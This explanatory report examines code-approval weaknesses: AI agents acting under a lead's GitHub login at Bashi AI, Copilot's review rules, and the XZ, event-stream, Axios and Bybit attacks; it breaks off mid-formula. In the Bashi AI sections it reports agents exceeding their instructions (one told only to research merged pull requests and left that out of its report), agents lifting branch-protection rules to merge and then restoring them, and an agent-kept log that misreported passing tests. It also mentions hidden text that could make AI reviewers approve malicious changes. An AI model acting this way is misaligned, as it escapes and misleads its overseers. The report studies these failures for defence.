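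The 27% figure reflects how Manji chose to work and isn't a reliable estimate for other companies. The study covers one private repository, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Its author directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with an AI model's help. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the code and transcripts are confidential. The finding that a person's approval and an agent's look identical is better supported, because it depends on how GitHub accounts work rather than on the sample.

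### Agents at the edges of the rules

Branch protection at Bashi AI covered only the main branch and the one that feeds the live product. On 14 October the orchestrator was handling a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below. One engineer had approved all eight within ten minutes. The orchestrator then used a single command to merge the upper seven, each into the one below, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request beneath it, so six of the seven were merged with an approval for an earlier revision and before the required test had started on the new one. GitHub allowed this because the merges went into working branches, which were not protected.

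The bottom pull request carried the combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, into the main branch. For this merge, GitHub cancelled the old approval, and the change went in only after a new approval and a passing test. No code entered the main branch without approval, and Manji considers the arrangement reasonable. But the project's history lists seven merges by the technical lead, six of them on outdated approvals, although an agent planned and carried out all seven.

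Approvals routinely become outdated when agents keep updating their work. From 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on a quarter of the pull requests because a later commit had changed the revision. Reviewers approved all but one of these pull requests again before the merge. In many cases the new commit only brought the branch up to date or rearranged its history. One engineer described approving a change again when its content was the same as "close to zero effort".

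Another weakness is that GitHub recorded the two conditional approvals as ordinary ones, so a script that merges any approved change could merge them before the conditions in the comments were met. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, which GitHub records separately from an approval.

Written instructions to the agents were not dependable either. On 19 August an agent told only to research a question and report back merged two pull requests and replaced another with a new one. The agent didn't mention this in its report, and the team found out through a routine query. After incidents like this one, the team wrote corrections as standing rules in files that later sessions read. It wrote 45 of these rules between 21 September and 8 October. A technical mechanism fully enforced 3 of them and partly enforced 7, and the other 35 existed only as text. An AI model helped classify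 the rules, and no second person checked the result.

Manji's login could change the protection settings, so the agents that used it could too. On 25 September one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, and agents merged nine pull requests before restoring it that afternoon. In the transition week, scripts run by agents repeatedly suspended a rule just before a merge and restored it straight afterwards, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure for a security fix. Of that week's 18 merges without the core gate property, 14 received an approval afterwards and 4 never did. Agent sessions made every settings change in the transcripts, but the transcripts would not include changes a person made on the website. In mid-October an auditor would have found the rules in place and nothing on GitHub's settings page to show that they had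 ever been off.

People shared logins and wrote careless scripts long before AI agents existed. Manji argues that agents made such lapses much faster and more frequent, and did so under a person's name, but introduced no new kind of failure.

### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub can apply special rules to an agent only if it can detect that an agent is acting. It can do this for its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers and acts under the agent's own name. According to GitHub's security page for the agent, it can write to only one branch per task and cannot approve or merge a pull request. A person must review and merge its work.

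GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when a developer asks Copilot for a change, her own approval "won't count toward the required number" and another reviewer must approve it. The rule in effect treats her as the change's author. Without it, she could request a change from Copilot, approve it as someone other than its author, and merge it with no second person involved.

GitHub's restriction on who can approve Copilot's pull requests wouldn't have affected the 71 approvals at Bashi AI. An agent that works through a developer's login opens pull requests in her name, and GitHub's ordinary rule stops her account from approving them. But her agent and a colleague's agent can approve each other's pull requests. GitHub's security page also describes the restriction only for pull requests that somebody asks Copilot to create. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*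 (2026) introduced a way for users to have the agent add commits to an existing pull request. GitHub's wording leaves it unclear whether a reviewer who does this on a colleague's pull request may then approve the result.

GitHub normally holds back the automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person presses a button, as it does for a stranger's contribution, because workflows may have access to secrets. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), administrators can now remove this step to get test results sooner.

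Copilot's commits are now signed too. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) explains that they appear as "Verified", which indicates that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it. Previously, the agent could not work in projects that require signed commits. A team may have adopted that requirement believing that it put a person behind every commit, but it no longer does.

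The commits at least name Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) also describes a permanent link from each commit to the log of the agent's work. This is a much better record than Bashi AI's, where markers depended on which session did the work. But a person becomes co-author by assigning the task, before there is any code to read, so co-authorship is not evidence of review.

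For some business customers, GitHub is also testing a record of which logged-in account uploaded each commit. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) describes how an intruder with a less important account could otherwise put a trusted maintainer's name on a commit. The record would expose this, but it would not reveal when an agent uploads code through the maintainer's own account.

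### When Copilot's review counts as the approval

Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let approvals from Copilot's code reviewer, a separate tool from the cloud agent, count toward a project's required approvals. GitHub says such an approval satisfies the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would". It lapses when new commits arrive. A review usually takes less than 30 seconds. In a project that requires one approval, Copilot's can be the only one. This is hard to reconcile with GitHub's *Application card*, which warns that the reviewer may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and says that careful human review should supplement it.

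Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch under review instead of from the accepted code. GitHub presents this as a convenient way for a team to try out new instructions before merging them. But it also lets whoever wrote the change, person or agent, rewrite the instructions Copilot uses to review it. Preventing Copilot from approving changes to its instruction files would be a sensible precaution.

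The new option may weaken the rule about requesters. GitHub (2026) had already extended the reviewer to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's instructions for the reviewer don't exclude approvals of Copilot's own code. If those approvals count, a developer could request a change, one Copilot tool could write it and another could approve it. A person would still have to merge it, but the developer who requested it could do that. The security page for the cloud agent calls for human review but doesn't mention approvals by the AI reviewer.

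Copilot's approvals are better evidence than those at Bashi AI in one respect, because they appear under Copilot's name. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) added fields that let other software identify Copilot's reviews. An auditor can then count the changes that only a machine approved and ask whether the company's policy allows that. The auditor would have no reason to ask this about the 71 approvals in Manji's name.

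### Keeping the agent's powers apart from the person's

An approval step restrains an agent only if the agent can't act without it. In Issues, GitHub's task tracker, people can approve an agent's suggested edits to labels and similar details. GitHub (2026) calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", since an agent with permission to change issues can make the edits directly. The same reasoning applies to code when an agent has a person's login.

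Manji recommends giving each agent role its own identity on the platform, so that its actions appear under its own name. Another project made this change in October 2026 after discovering the same problem. A separate identity doesn't limit what the agent can do, however, and its approval could still count because GitHub grants the rights to open and review pull requests together. The company also has to keep the developer's credentials out of the agent's reach, because an agent running on her computer can find her token and use that instead of its own identity.

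A project can stop agents' approvals from counting by listing only humans in its "code owners" file and requiring approval from one of them. Agents can still comment on and review changes. GitHub's rules can also require approval from particular teams or users for particular files, as Mergify's *Honor GitHub ruleset required reviewers* (2026) describes, so a company could require a named person's approval for its payment code and set looser rules for documentation. But these lists identify people by their accounts, so if a listed engineer lets an agent use her login, the agent's approval meets the requirement.

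Another GitHub option requires the latest upload to have approval from someone other than the account that made it. At Bashi AI, Manji's account sometimes added the last commit, to bring a branch up to date, and also gave the only approval. The option might have rejected some of those approvals, but Manji has not tested whether GitHub treats such an update as an upload that needs review.

The protection settings need separate safeguards because an agent that can edit them can remove all the others. The simplest measure is to give agents tokens without administrative permissions. GitHub requires such a permission even to change how thoroughly Copilot reviews a repository's code. Permissions below administrator level matter too. Anyone who could edit a project's code used to be able to dismiss a reviewer's objection and unblock a merge, according to the newsletter Main Branch, but administrators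 can now restrict this to chosen people. Someone must still hold administrator rights. In a company as small as Bashi AI, that is likely to be the person who runs the most agents, and they would need a second login that no agent can use.

The company should also log every change to the settings somewhere that agents can't write to. Bashi AI's change log, which agents helped to keep, wrongly recorded that four merges had passed their tests, because a script had read a summary of the results instead of the required test itself.

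None of these measures records who decided. Manji suggests attaching a session number to each agent's action and noting whose decision it carried out, but points out that a note the agent can write itself is not independent evidence. The person has to record the decision through a channel the agent cannot use, such as by approving the change from an account that no agent can access. The company should also state what that approval means. At Bashi AI, judging by the engineer's description, it means that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but did not necessarily read every line.

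Nobody has yet shown how well this combination works. Bashi AI regularly used only one of the eight measures on Manji's checklist during the study. Its merge script read the result of the required test on the final revision. Three days after the study ended, agents were still acting through the lead's account. Manji planned to give them their own identity before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals they had submitted. Human decisions would also take more of the team's time. The 71 merges happened within two weeks, so a three-person team would have had to make about five more approvals a day.

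## Approvers who are deceived or hostile

Keeping agents out of a person's account makes it more likely that a person made the decision, but that person may be dishonest or deceived. The signature is equally valid in either case, so nobody can detect the problem from it. If someone steals a signing key, its owner can disown what the thief signed. But a maintainer who approves malicious code on purpose won't report it, and one who approves it by mistake doesn't know there is anything to report.

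Volunteer projects are particularly exposed because they often grant publishing rights based on a person's work, even when the other maintainers have never met that person.

### How XZ Utils acquired a hostile maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Several Linux distributions had altered their remote-login service in a way that also loaded XZ's compression library. A backdoor in that library could therefore give an attacker hidden access to servers that had no obvious connection with file compression.

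The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the campaign in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch on 29 October 2021, and later sent more. On 22 April 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained a related project, XZ for Java. Collin apologised the same day for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

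In June the two accounts pushed harder. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that he was unpaid. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over one of the two projects. By the end of the month, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

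The accounts were probably fake. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked databases. Cox concludes that the pressure worked, and it may well have hurried Collin. But Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived, and Jia Tan's useful work gave him a good reason to.

Collin handed over control in stages. Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022, was merging changes directly by 30 December, and published a first release, version 5.4.2, on 18 March 2023. Jia Tan also gained access to the channels where a warning might arrive. Bug reports now went to both maintainers, and Google's automated testing service sent the faults it found to Jia Tan. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, which gave the attacker control of the site too.

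On 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan added the backdoor's code to the project, hidden inside files that looked like test data. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day with an altered script that built the hidden code into the library. When testers ran into errors that the backdoor caused, Jia Tan published a misleading fix, replaced the test files, giving a plausible explanation, and released version 5.6.1. More accounts with no other trace on the internet then urged Debian, a major distribution, to adopt the new version.

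Andres Freund, a software engineer who said he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because remote logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to the compression library and published a warning on 29 March. By then the malicious versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems, but a more efficient backdoor might have spread much further.

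### What signing and review would have changed at XZ

Jia Tan created and signed both malicious release archives, according to Collin's statement on Tukaani, the project's website. Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that the Fedora distribution had stored Jia Tan's public key alongside its XZ package since May 2023. Because the signatures were genuine, the new archives would presumably have passed a check against that key.

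Persson could not tell whether Jia Tan was an attacker or an honest developer whose key and accounts somebody had stolen. Freund considered both explanations but thought theft less likely, because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on various mailing lists. Freund relied on this behaviour because the signatures fitted both explanations equally well.

The project's commits had no signatures. Collin later reviewed them one by one, and in his notes on Tukaani he reports no sign that anybody had forged a committer's name. Compulsory commit signing would therefore have changed little, because Jia Tan would have signed the malicious commits too. The names on commits were also an imperfect guide to who had written the code, because the two maintainers had sometimes agreed to record work under each other's names.

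Signatures became more useful once people knew whom to distrust. Collin could state that he had created every archive with his signature on it. In a discussion titled *PSA*, users of the Julia programming language prepared a package from the older version 5.2.5, which contained none of Jia Tan's commits, and checked it against Collin's public key. Debian went back only as far as 5.4.5, which dates from Jia Tan's time as release manager. Choosing how far back to go is as difficult as choosing a revocation date for a stolen key, and with a hostile maintainer there may be no date before which the signatures are certainly safe.

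As a co-maintainer, Jia Tan could add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Two-party review would have shown the changes to Collin, but he might well have accepted them. The backdoor's code was in binary test files, which a person cannot read. The project had long documented that many such files were made by hand and had no better source code than the files themselves, so another one would not have looked odd.

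Collin did miss a smaller piece of sabotage, a stray full stop in a commit of late February 2024 that disabled one of XZ's security restrictions. The record names Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks it more likely that he overlooked the error than that somebody forged his name. Collin's own review supports this. Linux kernel reviewers faced a similar problem in the University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits" experiment, which used deliberately flawed patches.

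Even a perfect review of the public repository, where the project keeps its code and history, would have missed the script that activated the attack. Like many older projects, XZ published each release as an archive that a maintainer prepared on their own computer. These archives contain the source code and some scripts that standard tools generate, so users expect them to include files that aren't in the repository. Jia Tan altered one of those scripts. According to Tukaani, the malicious test files were harmless without the altered script. A distribution that built XZ straight from the repository would have received the hidden code without the script that activated it, and Arch Linux switched to that method as soon as the news broke. Regenerating the archive from the public source and comparing it with the published one, a similar check to reproducible builds, would also have revealed the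 change.

Jia Tan's earlier record gave little warning of the backdoor. Collin judged nearly all the commits from 2022 and 2023 to be sound, though he had corrected a memory leak and several other mistakes, and had sometimes given in after an argument. The first commit he identifies as preparation for the backdoor dates from January 2024. A project that judges newcomers by the quality of their work would have promoted Jia Tan.

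### A handover on request

The attacker in the 2018 event-stream incident had a much easier time. Event-stream was a popular JavaScript package whose author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. A newcomer called right9ctrl made a series of useful contributions, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, and Tarr accepted the newcomer's offer to take over.

On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer released a version of event-stream that added an outside component, flatmap-stream, which contained malicious code. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code targeted only the Copay cryptocurrency wallet and did nothing on other developers' machines. Once Copay's developers had built it into their app, the code stole the keys of customers who held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm removed the package on 26 November, 78 days after the release.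 Copay first said that no public release contained the code, then confirmed that several did.

In *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), Tarr defended his decision to give right9ctrl publishing rights. He wrote that sharing these rights with contributors had been common practice since npm's early days, and that right9ctrl had looked like someone trying to help. He compared running a popular package to a promotion that brings far more responsibility and no extra pay.

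Tarr knew what he was giving away and was mistaken only about the recipient. npm's records correctly showed right9ctrl as a maintainer, so a signature in that name would have been as valid as one in Tarr's. Tarr already wanted to give up the job, whereas at XZ somebody apparently had to invent impatient users to create demand for a new maintainer.

### The attacks attributed to Sapphire Sleet

An attacker who deceives an existing maintainer doesn't need to earn anyone's trust as a contributor. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026) links compromises of four npm packages to Sapphire Sleet, a group that steals cryptocurrency for North Korea. Amazon's analysts have medium confidence in the link, based on shared servers, methods and code. Only one of the four attacks, on Axios, took place in 2026. Microsoft (2026) attributes another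 attack that year, on the Mastra project's packages, to the same group with high confidence.

| Date | Packages | Who attributes it to Sapphire Sleet | How the attackers approached the maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | typo-crypto | AWS | Not known |
| September 2025 | debug, chalk and 16 others | AWS | Email about an expiring security setting |
| March 2026 | Axios | AWS and Microsoft | Fake company, Slack workspace and video call |
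| June 2026 | More than 140 Mastra packages | Microsoft | Not known |

AWS corrected its report on 11 August 2026 to specify that the attackers had tricked a trusted maintainer in the debug, chalk and Axios cases. Typo-crypto had few downloads, and the analysts think the group used it for practice.

Josh Junon maintained debug, chalk and other small packages that developers download about 2.6 billion times a week in total. He had never sought such a position. *We Got Lucky* (Eriksen, 2025) recounts from an interview with him that the chalk project invited him to join after he contributed fixes, and that he inherited debug from earlier maintainers. On 8 September 2025 he received an email that appeared to come from npm. It claimed that he had not updated his two-factor authentication for over a year and that npm would start locking such accounts two days later. *color npm package compromised*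 (fasterthanli.me, 2025) reproduces the email, which came from a look-alike domain registered three days earlier.

Junon followed the link on his phone and gave the attackers his password and a one-time code. He later wrote that the email had looked very legitimate, that his week had been stressful and that he should have paid more attention. The attackers changed his login details and locked him out for nearly 12 hours. According to OSV's *debug@4.4.2 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), the new version of debug worked exactly like the old one except that it tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments made in a web browser.

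The packages reached many computers but earned the attackers little. The security company Wiz found the malicious code in about 10% of the cloud environments it examined. The campaign also deceived a maintainer of the DuckDB database packages. Decipher (2025) reported that the wallets connected with the campaign held about $600. Eriksen attributes the limited damage to the attackers' narrow interest in cryptocurrency, since the same access would have let them steal cloud passwords.

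Attackers spent about two weeks approaching Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios. JavaScript programs use Axios to exchange data over the internet, and it has around 100 million downloads a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes Saayman's account at length. Somebody posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. The workspace had channels of LinkedIn posts, and profiles that appeared to belong to staff and other open-source maintainers. The attackers then scheduled a Microsoft Teams call, apparently with several people present. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he assumed was something for Teams, and it gave the attackers control of his computer.

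The attackers published two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March. When users reported the problem on GitHub, the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another member of the project noticed, warned users publicly and contacted npm, which removed the packages within three hours of the first release. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet. Google attributes it to a group it calls UNC1069, which Microsoft regards as overlapping with Sapphire Sleet, according to The Record.

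Other maintainers received similar approaches, and The Hacker News (2026) collected several of their accounts. Pelle Wessman, who maintains the testing tool Mocha, accepted an invitation to record a podcast. He refused to install a program when the fake recording site prompted him to, and refused again when the attackers asked him to type a command instead. Jean Burellier, a contributor to Node.js, received a LinkedIn message and then invitations to two Slack workspaces. During the call, he declined to install an update and suggested another time. The attackers then removed him from the workspaces and deleted the conversations. The Open Source Security Foundation later warned that unknown attackers were using a similar approach on other developers, according to Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating*.

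Experience doesn't fully explain who refused. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), Matteo Collina, who maintains the Fastify web framework, describes how he escaped an attack. He was busy, the request felt slightly odd, and he thinks he might have clicked if he had had more time that day. Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, says he often has to install meeting software at the last moment and agrees to everything so as not to be late. A rushed person may ignore an attacker or do what the attacker asks, so telling maintainers to be careful isn't a dependable defence.

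On 17 June 2026, attackers used an account at Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents, to add the same malicious component to more than 140 packages. Corneci (2026), in *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope*, reports that the account belonged to a former contributor whose publishing rights nobody had withdrawn. How the attackers took over the account is not publicly known. They had published a harmless version of the component on 16 June and replaced it with the harmful one about 20 minutes before the main attack, so anyone who inspected it on 16 June would have found ordinary code.

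### What AI changes

These deceptions took a lot of work. Jia Tan wrote competent code for more than two years, and the Axios attackers invented a company's worth of colleagues to deceive one man. AI can reduce the effort needed for both, but there is little evidence that attackers already use it this way.

In the Axios case, for example, Assured (2026) states that the attackers impersonated the company's founder with a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Saayman doesn't mention AI in his account. He wrote only that they had "cloned" the founder's likeness, which could equally mean that they used copied photographs on a false profile.

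AWS has observed attackers who publish a useful package, fix its bugs for weeks or months and wait until other projects depend on it. Others try to join existing projects. AWS doesn't attribute this work to AI agents. It says attackers can now generate convincing documentation, plausible commit histories and fake maintainer identities, but it gives no example of an agent that won a maintainer's trust or pressed one to hand over a project. It also predicts, plausibly, that attackers will hide instructions in malicious packages so that AI reviewers pass them as safe.

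Judging by XZ, building contributor records would be the more worrying use. The pressure on Collin consisted of a handful of emails from two accounts, which one person could write in an afternoon, whereas the patches took much more work. Coding agents can now produce a steady supply of competent patches, so a long list of useful contributions is weaker evidence of commitment than it was in 2021. Agents can't shorten the time a cautious project waits before promoting someone, but one operator could run dozens of false contributors in different projects and would need only one of them to become a maintainer.

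Recognising that an agent wrote a patch wouldn't show that the contributor was hostile, since many honest developers use agents too. Overworked maintainers might also use agents to clear the kind of backlog that made Collin and Tarr receptive to an offer of help.

Attackers may also find it easier to deceive an agent than a person. If hidden text in a change causes a reviewing agent to approve it, the attacker gets a valid approval without fooling any human. In an arrangement like Bashi AI's, the record would even show a person's name.

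### Which defences would have helped

Identity checks would have hindered Jia Tan and right9ctrl, about whom the other developers knew almost nothing. However, an attacker with a government's resources could probably pass them, just as impostors and shell companies have obtained code-signing certificates. A video call is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be, as the Axios attackers showed by staging one. Compulsory checks would also drive away honest volunteers who prefer to work under a pseudonym. The checks would have made no difference in the cases of Junon and Saayman, because both were who they claimed to be.

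Waiting periods for new maintainers work only against impatient attackers. npm still described right9ctrl as a new maintainer when the malicious event-stream release appeared. A rule that newcomers cannot publish alone for their first six months might have prevented that release, or at least delayed it. The same rule would not have stopped Jia Tan, who published releases for 11 months before adding the backdoor. Projects could also withdraw rights that nobody has used for some time, which takes little effort and would probably have protected Mastra.

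Users can instead wait before they install a new release. OpenAI's system for signing its Mac apps automatically downloaded the malicious version of Axios, and the company had to replace its code-signing certificates. Collina points out that OpenAI had set no minimum age for new packages. A delay of one day would have been enough, because npm removed the package within three hours. The same delay would not have stopped event-stream, which went undetected for 78 days, or XZ, whose first malicious release was public for 34 days. Waiting also depends on somebody examining the release in the meantime. Freund, for example, found the XZ backdoor because he was running a release that contained it.

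Hardware keys and passkeys can defeat some deceptions. The attackers could use Junon's one-time code because such a code is valid wherever its owner types it. A hardware key or passkey ties its response to the address of the website that requests it, so a response given to a fake npm site doesn't work on the real one. This offers little protection once the attacker controls the maintainer's computer. The security executive Feross Aboukhadijeh told The Hacker News that neither two-factor authentication nor publishing through a build pipeline matters in that situation.

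Collina agrees, and calls provenance "worse than useless" in such cases because it makes a malicious package look trustworthy. The Mastra attack suggests that he goes too far. Earlier versions of the main Mastra package had all come from the project's build pipeline, but the attackers published theirs by hand, which helped Microsoft detect the compromise. If npm had accepted Mastra releases only from the pipeline, the attackers would also have needed permission to change the public source code, where other people might have noticed. After the attack on Axios, Saayman outlined changes to the project that included publishing through a pipeline. For the most popular packages, Collina would also require a second maintainer to approve each release.

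Money and practical help address the reason Collin and Tarr accepted strangers. Tarr proposed that companies either pay maintainers or help maintain the packages they use, and he preferred the second. The difficulty with shared maintenance is that Jia Tan and right9ctrl offered it too. An engineer lent by a company is at least known to their employer, but can be fooled as easily as Saayman was.

AWS and other organisations have jointly committed $12.5 million to defending open-source software against AI-driven attacks. That would not pay for much of anyone's time if it were spread over the many thousands of packages companies rely on. Collin opened an account for donations in January 2025, nearly ten months after Freund's discovery.

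## Whether the approver saw what was signed

If the software that displays a change is faulty or an attacker controls it, an honest maintainer can read one change carefully and unknowingly sign another.

Cryptographers call the property that would prevent this "what you see is what you sign". Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase in 1998, according to *What is WYSIWYS?*, published by Cryptomathic, the company Landrock founded. The phrase means that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and that she can sign a document only if nobody has tampered with it.

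Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong", since a signer never sees the bits themselves, only one possible representation of them. They replace it with two requirements. The program that displays a document and the device that signs it must receive exactly the same string of bits, doc. And if F_S is everything the signer's computer does to turn doc into an image, and F_V is what a later reader's computer does, then

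F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where ≡ means "has the same meaning". The two images needn't be identical. An order sent by fax is still the same order when it arrives blurred, as long as the recipient can read all of it.

Meeting either requirement on an ordinary computer is hard. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle because nobody can realistically establish whether it is free of tampering. Their solution works directly only for plain text. Source code is mostly plain text, but reviewers usually read it on a web page that someone else's servers assemble.

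### The Bybit theft

The costliest known failure of this kind happened at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 21 February 2025. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). It included 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025).

Bybit kept this money in a multi-signature wallet, a program on the Ethereum network that releases funds only when enough authorised people have signed the same transaction. Bybit required three signatures. Its staff prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by a supplier, Safe, and signed them with keys on separate hardware devices.

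The attackers reached Bybit through its supplier, Safe. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) summarises findings by Safe and the security firm Mandiant. On 4 February a Safe developer, one of very few with high-level access, downloaded a malicious project, probably after being tricked into it. The attackers then used stolen session tokens to enter Safe's cloud account without passing its multi-factor checks. An archived copy of Safe's website from 19 February already contained their altered script, according to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*. The script acted only on Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably the attackers' own, so the website worked normally for other customers.

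On 21 February, Bybit's staff set out to make a routine transfer from this wallet to another of the company's wallets. Rivas and colleagues worked out from the script what must have happened each time somebody signed:

1. Safe's page displayed the intended transfer.
2. When the signer chose to sign, the script swapped in a different transaction and sent it to the signer's hardware device.
3. The signer confirmed on the device, which signed the substituted transaction.
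4. The script attached the new signature to the original transaction, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

The substituted transaction gave control of the wallet to a program the attackers had written. Once the attackers had three valid signatures, they submitted the transaction and took the money. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), citing interim findings by the forensic firm Sygnia, reports that they put clean files back on Safe's servers two minutes later. Sygnia found no sign that they had entered Bybit's systems.

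The supplier's statement (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025) describes a "disguised malicious transaction" and reports that outside researchers found no vulnerability in the source code of Safe's website or in the wallet program. This is consistent with the theft, because the attackers altered the files that Safe's servers sent to browsers and did not need a flaw in the source.

### An accurate display that nobody could read

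The signers had one display that the attackers didn't control, the small screen on each hardware device. Some devices can show the separate fields of a transaction, and others ask the user to sign without showing what the transaction means. Rivas and colleagues don't know which kind Bybit used, so they compared the genuine and substituted transactions on a device that shows the fields. The two looked slightly different, but much of each was long strings of digits and letters. The most important change was in one field, which read 1 instead of 0 and allowed outside code to run with the wallet's authority. Even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it, since Bybit had legitimately signed a similar transaction on 14 January.

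Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. He admitted that he hadn't fully checked the transaction on his device, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*. Careful checking was barely possible. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a proposal for clearer signing requests, includes a picture of a hardware device showing a prompt to verify the 54th field of a Safe transaction, with more to follow. Realistically, nobody will check them all, so approving such a transaction is much the same as signing blind. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, likewise concludes that the Bybit transaction was too complex for a person to verify even when a device broke it into fields. It argues for "clear signing", in which the device explains in ordinary words what the transaction will do.

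### Why three signers did no better than one

Companies require several signatures on the assumption that the signers' mistakes are at least partly independent. If three people each have an even chance of noticing a fraudulent transaction, and those chances are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight. At Bybit, the signers all relied on the same false page. Sygnia found the altered script on every computer that had started or signed the transaction. A fourth or fifth signer using Safe's website would have seen the same seemingly routine transfer.

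Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggests that each signer recalculate the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and compare it, byte by byte, with the hash on the hardware device. This would probably have worked, because the hash of the routine transfer would have differed from the one on the device, and signers could have seen the difference without understanding the transaction. Even one signer with a clean copy of Safe's website might have been enough to prevent the theft, because that person would have signed the routine transfer and the wallet wouldn't have counted the signature towards the fraudulent one.

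Software could also have caught the fraud. If Rivas and colleagues' reconstruction is right, Safe's server stored a legitimate transaction with a signature that didn't match it, without flagging the mismatch. They found that Safe has since added a check that rejects such mismatches. Safe's developers have also built a system that checks every proposed transaction against fixed rules, such as a ban on unauthorised outside code. Bankless' *The $1.4B Hack That Safenet Was Built to Prevent* points out that such rules apply whatever the signer's screen shows.

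### How the same gap arises with code

A reviewer can approve code she hasn't seen even when the website she uses hasn't been attacked. She often begins with the summary at the top of a pull request, which the coding agent may have written. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines descriptions that don't match the code. It warns that agents write these descriptions without human oversight and could produce misleading ones at scale. A wrong summary does the most harm in a large change, where the reviewer uses it to decide which files to open.

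The code itself can also mislead her, because some characters are invisible or look almost identical to others. She will probably skip tool-generated files, such as a list of exact component versions that runs to thousands of lines. Skipping them is usually sensible, but her approval covers them too, and the XZ attacker altered a file of this kind.

Coding agents also ask for approval before they run commands, but the reviewer sees the command instead of its result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that misused their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm to someone, and the rest describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness with no known victim.

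The researchers classed 31 of the 290 reports as "uninformative approval", meaning that the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some prompts contained long chains of instructions that few people could interpret. Others were too short to be informative, such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever setup.py contains. In about 80 reports, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to escape the constant prompts. Some reports fell into both groups, and user review played a part in 105 altogether.

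These numbers don't show how often approval prompts fail, since people rarely file a report when a prompt works. An AI agent did much of the labelling, although the researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand and reviewed the rest. But the examples show that a user can read an entire prompt and still not know what she is agreeing to.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to ask for approval after the agent has acted. Their system, YoloFS, holds all the agent's changes in a separate area. The user then sees which files the agent actually added, altered or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. Holding back changes can't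 undo an agent's reading of a password or key, so YoloFS still requires the user's approval before allowing access to sensitive files.

### Tying an approval to what the approver was shown

GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes, as it often did at Bashi AI. But a reviewer may also rely on test results, security warnings and the agent's summary, all of which can change while the code stays the same.

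A stricter record covers the evidence as well. Let R be the hash of the revision and E the hash of a file that contains everything the system presented to her. Her device then produces the signature

s = Sign(H(R ‖ E))

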